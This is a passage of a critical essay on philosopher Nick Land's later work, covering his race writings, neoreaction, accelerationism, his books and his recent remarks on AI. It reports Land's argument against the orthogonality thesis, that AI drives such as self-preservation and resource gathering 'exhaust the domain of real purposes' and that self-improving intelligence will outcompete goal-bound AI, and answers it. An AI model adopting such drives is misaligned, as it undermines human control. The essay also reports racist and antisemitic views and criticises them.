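Seven of the ten instalments belong to the fourth part, which is mostly about race, but the subject comes up earlier. Land quotes Yarvin asking what evidence there is that all human beings are born with identical potential for neurological development. Land does not claim to settle the question, but says that whatever the merits of "human biological diversity or uniformity", society tolerates only belief in uniformity, and that people hold it as a religious tenet. But political equality has never required people to have identical brains, and nobody thinks siblings must be equally clever to deserve the same vote. Land would also need to show that average differences between races are genetic, and calling belief in uniformity a dogma does not show this.

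Land was less guarded in "Hyper-racism" (2014), where he argues that racists who want to preserve the existing races and anti-racists who expect them to mix are both out of date. He says successful people increasingly marry each other, and he treats social status as a rough measure of intelligence. He expects the elite to breed itself into a new species, with humanity splitting along an axis "whose inferior pole is refuse". He thinks genetic engineering will speed this up because the rich will get it first. He compares this elite to space colonists, since he expects the journey into space to select for superior genes.

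History doesn't support the claim about marriage. Many Indian castes have married almost entirely within the group for well over a thousand years, and they have not begun to turn into separate species. Genetic engineering might produce new species faster, but then the marriages would hardly matter. Wark calls Land's position a racism of the genotype, unlike the older kind, which went by appearance. Its reasoning is circular because, as Wark says, it treats whoever succeeds as having been genetically superior all along.

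Critics disagree about how far this separates him from white nationalists. In a 2018 article quoted by Collegium Wikia, Vincent Le stresses that white nationalists want capitalism to benefit the West, while Land values it because it will make human beings obsolete. The end of "The Dark Enlightenment" supports Le, since Land looks forward there to people redesigning their own biology, and advises racial nationalists who want grandchildren that look like them to "think face tentacles". In *Speculative Whiteness*, a study of science fiction and the far right, Jordan Carroll partly agrees, noting that Land welcomes high-status East Asians into his elite. But Carroll finds that Land shares white nationalists' hostility to Black people. In the post "Revenge of the Nerds", Land divides humanity into productive nerds and parasitic masses, and Carroll shows that he describes the masses in the stock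 language of white supremacy, as violent, oversexed and unable to plan. Carroll's argument is more convincing, because Land can look forward to the end of all races and still slander Black people now.

Land distinguished neoreaction (NRx) from the alt-right, the loose online movement of white nationalists and their allies that became prominent during Trump's 2016 campaign. He called the alt-right "populist" and "in significant ways anti-capitalist", and so "a very different beast to NRx" (quoted in Wikipedia). The two did differ on government, though this does not show what he thought about race. The alt-right wanted a state that acted for white people as a people, while Land wanted many small states competing for residents. The title of Bauer and Tomažin's (2017) interview with him, *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, came from Land.

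Land soon lost a teaching job over those views. The New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school for philosophy and art where he had been teaching a course on accelerationism, ended the relationship in March 2017 over several of his tweets from that year. According to the contributor note in Triple Ampersand, which the Centre publishes, he had "espoused intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants". Activists had also been campaigning against him. Shut Down LD50, a group formed to protest against a London gallery that had given neoreactionaries a platform, argued in a text on e-flux, an art website, that nobody could separate Land's philosophy from his politics. The group compared his "inward-mating economic elite" to the Nazis' well-bred Aryans.

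### Intelligence and acceleration

On Outside in, Land also attacked the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he also argued that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had listed some of these, such as self-preservation, efficiency and gathering resources. In "Against Orthogonality" (2013), Land claims that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because nature has only ever produced final goals by letting a means grow until it became an end. In "Will-to-Think", he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values unpredictably. Land says that refusing it means trusting something above intelligence, and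 that those who refuse will lose to those who don't. He concludes that an intelligence that pursues its own improvement will outcompete one that serves an arbitrary goal. But self-improvement may remain only a means. A machine that wants paperclips has reason to become more intelligent because that would get it more paperclips, and it could compete just as hard while taking care to keep its goal. Gandhi could likewise look for a safer pill. Land's point about nature can also be used against him, because evolution gave us a love of music and of our children, and few people value thinking above both. In *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), the blogger Malcolm Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible but sides with humans, answering that in a world without higher purposes he may choose any goal he likes, including the happiness of human societies.

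In May 2017, two months after the New Centre dropped him, Land published "A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism" in the online magazine *Jacobite*. He explains accelerationism through feedback, as he had in the 1990s. He also argues that thinking is slow, so if technology keeps speeding up, people will have less time to consider each problem than the last, until they can no longer make any decision in time. He rejects the left accelerationists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose 2013 manifesto called for faster technology without capitalism. Land sees technological acceleration and capitalism as a single process that keeps destroying and rebuilding itself, so he thinks opponents of capitalism have nothing to add.

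The essay's best point is about time, and it doesn't depend on Land's politics. People who want to regulate a fast technology face this difficulty, but they needn't give up, because they can also try to slow the technology down. Land would say competition makes this impossible, but competitors have sometimes agreed to hold back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited anti-ballistic missiles in 1972.

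### One project or a swerve to the right?

Compact argues that Land never stopped being an accelerationist. He wanted to free capitalism from the human security system in the 1990s and from the Cathedral in the 2010s. The magazine attributes the change to disappointment. The upheaval he had predicted for 1996 didn't come, the dotcom bubble burst, and social media tied people more firmly to the identities that the CCRU had hoped the internet would dissolve. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a *New Yorker* profile reposted by Kritik Bakış, describes a hard swerve to the right.

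The best evidence for Compact's view is a 2013 post in which Land replied to the novelist Charlie Stross. A hostile blogger reproduces it in Neon Vagabond's *Re-accelerationism*. In the post, Land describes the Cathedral as a brake on industrial capitalism. He says that if you work out what it would take to prevent a technological and commercial singularity, "the Cathedral is what it will be". Except for one name, this is the same argument as in "Machinic Desire". Land had also given up on the left long before he joined the neoreactionaries. He was calling for more markets in 1993, and in a 2007 essay he wrote that all that survived of Marx was "a psychological bundle of resentments and disgruntlements".

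Wark goes too far in suggesting that Land's early work was already hostile to the Cathedral. In the passage Wark quotes, Land writes of "the gloomy cathedral of our history" while discussing Kant on the sublime, not universities or newspapers. Haworth (2023), in *Post-punk, Industrial Culture Zines, and the Information Dark Age*, gives a better reason to look for the roots of Land's later politics in the 1990s. He traces the CCRU's approach to media back to British fanzines of the 1980s, whose editors had abandoned punk's democratic ideals, taken up the occult and flirted with authoritarian imagery. But Haworth calls those fanzines left-libertarian, and many of their readers never became reactionaries.

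*The New Yorker* is right about nearly everything except the economics. In 1988 Land called immigration controls proto-fascist, and in 2017 he lost a job over tweets about immigrants. In 1993 he counted the state and the family among the barriers that capital would break down. By 2012 he was recommending a state with a chief executive, and his new allies included religious conservatives and ethno-nationalists. He still wrote in 2013 that "Rulers of any kind" did not much inspire him, although he had just argued for better rulers in a long essay.

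Neither account mentions that Land had completely reversed his view of waste. In his book on Bataille, he had celebrated spending that serves no purpose. In "The Dark Enlightenment" he defends saving and forethought against "sterile, orgiastic consumerism". He even praises markets for making people feel the consequences of their mistakes and correct them, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. He could answer that thrifty people supply the capital for runaway growth, but that would not refute Bataille's point about the limits of growth.

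## The later books and renewed public attention, 2011 to 2026

While Land was writing city guides in Shanghai, two people from his Warwick circle collected his essays from the 1990s in *Fanged Noumena*, whose title borrows Kant's term for things in themselves. The editors were Ray Brassier, who had studied with Land, and Robin Mackay, now Maya B. Kronic, who had belonged to the CCRU. Kronic's press, Urbanomic, published the book in March 2011.

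### Fanged Noumena

The book contains 30 pieces in 670 pages, from the 1988 essay on Kant to blog posts of the mid-2000s. Many had appeared only in small journals or art catalogues, and Land's publisher describes the mid-1990s papers as "long the subject of rumour and vague legend". The editors thought earlier readers couldn't believe that Land meant what he said, and they hoped the volume would infect a new generation. Land did not object, but he told Kronic that the work belonged to "another life" and that he couldn't remember writing half of it.

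The book did find new readers. In *Cyberphilosophy* (Ilnicki, 2013), a Polish reviewer says he found Land through an internet search. He liked the mixture of Deleuze and cybernetics, but found no original thought in the first essays and was left intellectually unsatisfied. Urbanomic now lists a fifth edition. Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, calls it the thirteenth, perhaps counting reprints, and says the book is on "art school kids' bedside tables everywhere".

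The speculative realists already knew Land's work when *Fanged Noumena* was published in 2011. He had taught two of them, Ray Brassier and Iain Hamilton Grant, and their movement had begun four years earlier. The book let other readers see what they had taken from him.

At a 2010 conference on accelerationism, Brassier had also pointed out a serious problem with Land's position. He said that someone who always tries to intensify the process reaches a point where "there is no agency left", because the process has dissolved the person doing the intensifying. If so, accelerationism can't be a plan of action for anybody. Land later came close to agreeing when he called mankind capital's temporary host, yet he has continued to recommend things to people. In 2017 Brassier told *The Guardian* that Land had ended up with "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff".

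### Time loops and horror stories

*Templexity* (2014), an e-book from Urbanatomy, develops the idea of time behind Land's "invasion from the future". His main example is *Looper* (2012), a thriller in which gangsters send people 30 years into the past for hired gunmen to kill. One gunman's next target is his older self. Land admits that the plot doesn't make sense when examined closely. He is interested in the loop it shares with other time-travel stories, in which the future produces the past that produces it, so that nothing in the loop came first.

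Land thinks time loops exist and that stories about time travellers misdescribe them. He bases his claim that Shanghai is a real time machine on thermodynamics, in which time runs in the direction that total disorder grows. A city builds up order inside its limits by taking in energy and pushing out heat and waste, but a refrigerator does the same. Both always increase total disorder, because they create more outside than they remove inside, and neither sends anything into the past.

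He does better with the business side of the film. The young gunman plans to retire to France, until a boss who has come back from the future tells him to go to China. The script originally sent him to Paris, but the production moved those scenes to Shanghai after a Chinese company put up money. Expectations about China's future had changed the film's picture of the future, and the film then advertised China to the world. Land treats this as the future working through the market. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who helped to compile *Fanged Noumena*, objects in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025) that Land has turned a "contingent commercial constraint" into destiny. Negarestani is right about the film, since a producer's wish for Chinese money in 2012 fully explains the change.

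Land's arguments about the Outside face a difficulty, because describing what nobody can conceive means conceiving it. Fiction let him avoid this problem. In blog posts on what he called abstract horror, he wrote that the genre should present the unknown without making it known, and he tried to do this in two novellas from Time Spiral Press. In *Phyl-Undhu* (2014), parents enter the virtual world that has absorbed their daughter. In *Chasm* (2015), a company hires a small crew to sink a sealed cargo in the deep ocean. The men stop sleeping, and Land never reveals what the container holds.

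*Phyl-Undhu* also takes up the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from developing into civilizations that spread through space. The galaxy is old and looks empty, so at least one step in that process must be extremely hard, and if we haven't passed it yet, it will probably destroy us. The Filter suits abstract horror because we infer it only from what is missing. It fits less well with the technocapital singularity, because if civilizations regularly gave way to machines that gathered resources without limit, we ought to see those machines.

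Vincent Le reads these stories as a continuation of Land's attack on human self-importance. They avoid the contradiction in the essays, because a storyteller can withhold something without describing it. But a writer can make readers feel dread even when there is nothing behind what is withheld, so their dread isn't evidence of anything outside themselves.

### Books made from blogs

Most of the later volumes reprint what Land wrote online. Imperium Press, a small reactionary publisher, brought out *The Dark Enlightenment* in 2022, ten years after the essay appeared. Passage published *Xenosystems*, a selection of posts from Outside in. *Nick Land November*, a 2025 column in the art magazine Spike, calls Passage alt-right. A German bookseller lists the hardback (Land, 2025) under 21 August 2025, but jessicata (2024) had already discussed the book in *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong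 on 17 September 2024, so the first edition must date from 2024 at the latest.

On 21 February 2025 the Noumena Institute published *Urban Future*, *Occult Xenosystems* and *Outsideness* (Land, 2025), a 132-page collection of writing from 2013 to 2023. Shoggoth Verlag published *Outsideness 2013-2023: Shoggoth Philosophy* in 2026.

Routledge had sold Land's work to academics, and Urbanomic sold it to artists and philosophers. Passage offers an "NRx Bundle" for $127.95, so it clearly expects customers who collect neoreactionary books. The bundle shows that Land's political writing has a willing publisher, but it is weaker evidence of who reads him. The LessWrong reviewer had met several "Landians" and agreed with them that *Xenosystems* is the best place to start, because opening with something as academic as *Fanged Noumena* now seems "overly pretentious". Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A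 Queer Accelerationism!*, instead looks to the early essays for a queer future that the later Land doesn't offer. The paper on Land and law that Legal Theory Blog announced in December 2026 also returns to an early essay. Land's political turn has not driven these readers away, but they tend to use the work he wrote before it.

### Providence, and AI as a liberal technology

In October 2023 Land opened an account on X called Xenocosmography, where he wrote more about religion and numerology than before. Hurst found him advocating "Gnostic Calvinism" there and posting crime statistics about race and antisemitic theories. He also wrote a series of essays for Compact on providence, the doctrine that God directs history towards an end. He returned to the subject in an October 2025 debate with Aleksandr Dugin, a far-right Russian philosopher.

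Land starts from Goethe's *Faust*, where the devil Mephistopheles calls himself part of a power that always works for evil and always brings about good. If God governs everything, even the devil serves him. Land finds the same pattern in economics. Bernard Mandeville argued in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) that vices such as vanity and greed make a society rich, and Adam Smith argued that people pursuing their own gain may benefit the public without intending to. On Land's reading of both, order comes from below and nobody at the top has to plan it. He calls this the Empty Summit and identifies it with the Whigs, the English party of commerce and limited monarchy.

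He told Compact that today's AI belongs to this tradition. The neural networks he had backed in "Meltdown" have won, and he says of a large language model, "You train it, rather than being able to program it." He said that nobody knows what is going on inside one, and called its success "a sort of eschatological moment of triumphant liberal technology" (eschatology is the doctrine of the end of the world). In his view, greed and rivalry drive companies to build AI, no one is in charge of the whole process, and providence works through it as it does through the devil.

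Training a neural network is unlike running a market, though Land is right that nobody writes the rules inside the network. Buyers and sellers each have their own aims, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network to improve a score that its makers chose. Mandeville is also an awkward source of support for Land, because he wrote that private vices could become public benefits through the management of "a skilful politician", which again puts someone in charge.

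Land's theology causes more problems for his position than his economics does. He told Dugin that it must be heretical to think anything could throw God's plan off course, and he used this against people who fear that AI will. But if nothing can, then regulators can't either, and the Cathedral has been serving providence too. Because the argument fits every outcome, it gives nobody a reason to speed AI up instead of slowing it down.

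Compact regards providence as Land's old idea of an invasion from the future, put in religious language. The two ideas do have the same structure, since in both a force outside history pulls people towards an end they didn't choose. But Land has given up an important idea from his book on Bataille, that the universe expends itself for no purpose, because under providence nothing is wasted.

Some of Land's 2025 remarks about AI were practical forecasts that, unlike his claims about providence, could turn out to be wrong. In a July podcast that d'Ancona quotes, he rejected the idea that machines will leave feeling and empathy to humans, saying that language models do "stunningly well" at "all the squishy stuff". He predicted that people would take their traumas to these models and that families would put robots in charge of elderly relatives because human care would bankrupt everyone.

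### Silicon Valley, Tucker Carlson and the San Francisco party

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named Land one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism in a 2023 manifesto. His list has dozens of names, including Adam Smith and Andy Warhol, so Land's inclusion is weak evidence that Andreessen had read him closely. Palladium magazine's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) engaged with Land more seriously. It called him accelerationism's sharpest thinker and looked for a moral outlook that would let people confront his arguments without giving up human agency.

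Land reached a much larger audience in autumn 2025, when the writer and producer Conrad Flynn discussed him on Tucker Carlson's show. On 6 October, *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism* (Muhammad, 2025) described the appearance as recent. Carlson looked baffled by a printout of the CCRU's number diagram, which Flynn said Land used to contact demons called lemurs. Flynn also said that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley".

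Land told Compact that he had "no idea" whether this was true and that he wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He called Flynn a "master of narrative" but thought Flynn had the story backwards. Land said he had not put a strange idea into the heads of engineers, because "That stuff is coming back to us", meaning from the future.

Monica Sobchak asked Land about the demons for *The Spectator*, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. He first answered mildly that the self is porous and that some of our thoughts come from outside it. Few people would deny this, since we get our language and most of our ideas from others. But he then said of the lemurs that "They're not metaphors", and accepted "time-traveling AIs from the future" as roughly the right description. To show that people receive messages from beyond, he told a story about a Canadian professor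 whose graduate students made up a religion, performed its rituals and began to have unsettling experiences. If this happened, it supports the sceptic, because the students had the experiences even though they knew they had invented the religion.

Land also told Sobchak that "Universalism is a by-product of empire". He described it as a story the English needed once their trade had brought many peoples under one system. He had said something similar in 1988 on behalf of the peoples outside, but he now worries about the English. He calls himself "a demographic-reconstruction alarmist because I like liberalism", arguing that liberal societies depend on trust and can absorb newcomers only within limits. D'Ancona reports that Land also professes "race realism" and thinks a Democratic victory in 2028 would be "an utter catastrophe" because of the immigration that would follow.

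Land denied that Donald Trump's return to office was a "prophetic vindication" and told Compact, "This isn't the near future that I was seeing."

There is little evidence for D'Ancona's warning that "The people who are building our future are listening to Nick Land", and AI companies would have had enough reason to build what they are building without him. The Spike columnist offers a better explanation for the attention Land receives, arguing that he was partly right about runaway capital, but that it has taken the form of weak labour protection and technology firms investing in each other. In the columnist's account, these failures result from ordinary policy, and talk of demons makes them seem inevitable.

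In February 2026 Land went to San Francisco for what VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* calls his "Arrival Party". He met Curtis Yarvin there for the first time and spoke with him on stage, 14 years after writing "The Dark Enlightenment" around Yarvin's ideas. One guest quoted by Hurst called the talk "old fogey" and "proof that the Dark Enlightenment is over". VICE also describes the musician Grimes working up the courage to approach Land through a crowd of admirers.

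### Le's defence and Negarestani's attack

Le wrote most of *Unknown Lands*, the first book-length study of Land's ideas, in 2017 and 2018. Index Press, a small Melbourne publisher, published it in 2025. Le thinks Land changed sides each time because he wanted to break human narcissism by making us face our own extinction. In 1988 Land expected revolution to do this, but by 1993 he thought capitalism and AI would do it better.

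In an essay for Aeon, which QOSHE reposted as *The no-human future* (2026), Le uses this reading to distinguish Land from two groups that have taken over the word accelerationism. Le traces the word to a 2010 book by Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea, who applied it to theorists who wanted to radicalize capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". White supremacist terrorists now use it for attempts to start a race war, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to it. "Effective accelerationists", a movement two pseudonymous Twitter users began in 2022, expect unrestricted technology to solve humanity's problems. Andreessen writes in the same spirit that the techno-capital machine "serves us". Le argues that both groups want acceleration to deliver something to people, while Land foresaw a future without people.

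This separates Land's philosophy from the terrorists' strategy, since the process he describes makes white people as dispensable as everyone else. He is closer to Andreessen. Both recommend unrestrained competition, but they disagree about who will survive to benefit from it. Le attributes a single motive to Land, the wish to puncture human self-importance, which fits the 1990s better than the years since. If that were his only motive, he would have no reason to care who moves to England, and a plan for states with shareholders is a political programme.

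In December 2025, Negarestani argued that Land's position can't be challenged by reasons. If someone objects to runaway technology, Land can attribute the objection to the human security system or the Cathedral instead of answering it. Selection then settles every dispute, because whatever wins counts as right. Negarestani replies that winning doesn't prove something is right. A price, for instance, shows what people pay under existing scarcity and coercion, but not whether those conditions are good. Land also argues that if everything we want leads through Pythia, his name for a superintelligence, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani objects that needing something to reach a goal doesn't make it the goal, since he needs oxygen to write but doesn't write for the sake of oxygen.

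Le had defended Land against Negarestani's philosophy in a 2019 article, "Spirit in the Crypt". He argued that Negarestani mistakes the rules of human discussion for the rules of all intelligence. In his view, superior minds would weed out our illusions better than debate can, and "only time will tell" which ideas survive. Le has a point, since a bridge's collapse shows an engineer's mistake more decisively than a committee can. But it does so only because everyone had agreed that the bridge should stand. Land rarely says in advance what would count as failure. He did when he predicted an upheaval for 1996, which didn't happen.

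Land could instead reply that he is describing what will happen and doesn't need to justify it. That would defend his forecast that machines will replace us, which could be true however much we dislike it. But he also makes value judgments, calling one election result a catastrophe and China's former rulers wise, and these still need justifying.

Triple Ampersand's polemicist nevertheless overstates his case. Land gave reasons against the orthogonality thesis that his critics could and did answer, and he admitted that Trump's return had surprised him. Negarestani also attributes Land's popularity on the left to exhaustion, and Land's enthusiasm for China to "the familiar expatriate fantasy". These remarks don't answer Land on their own, but the argument about selection doesn't depend on them.
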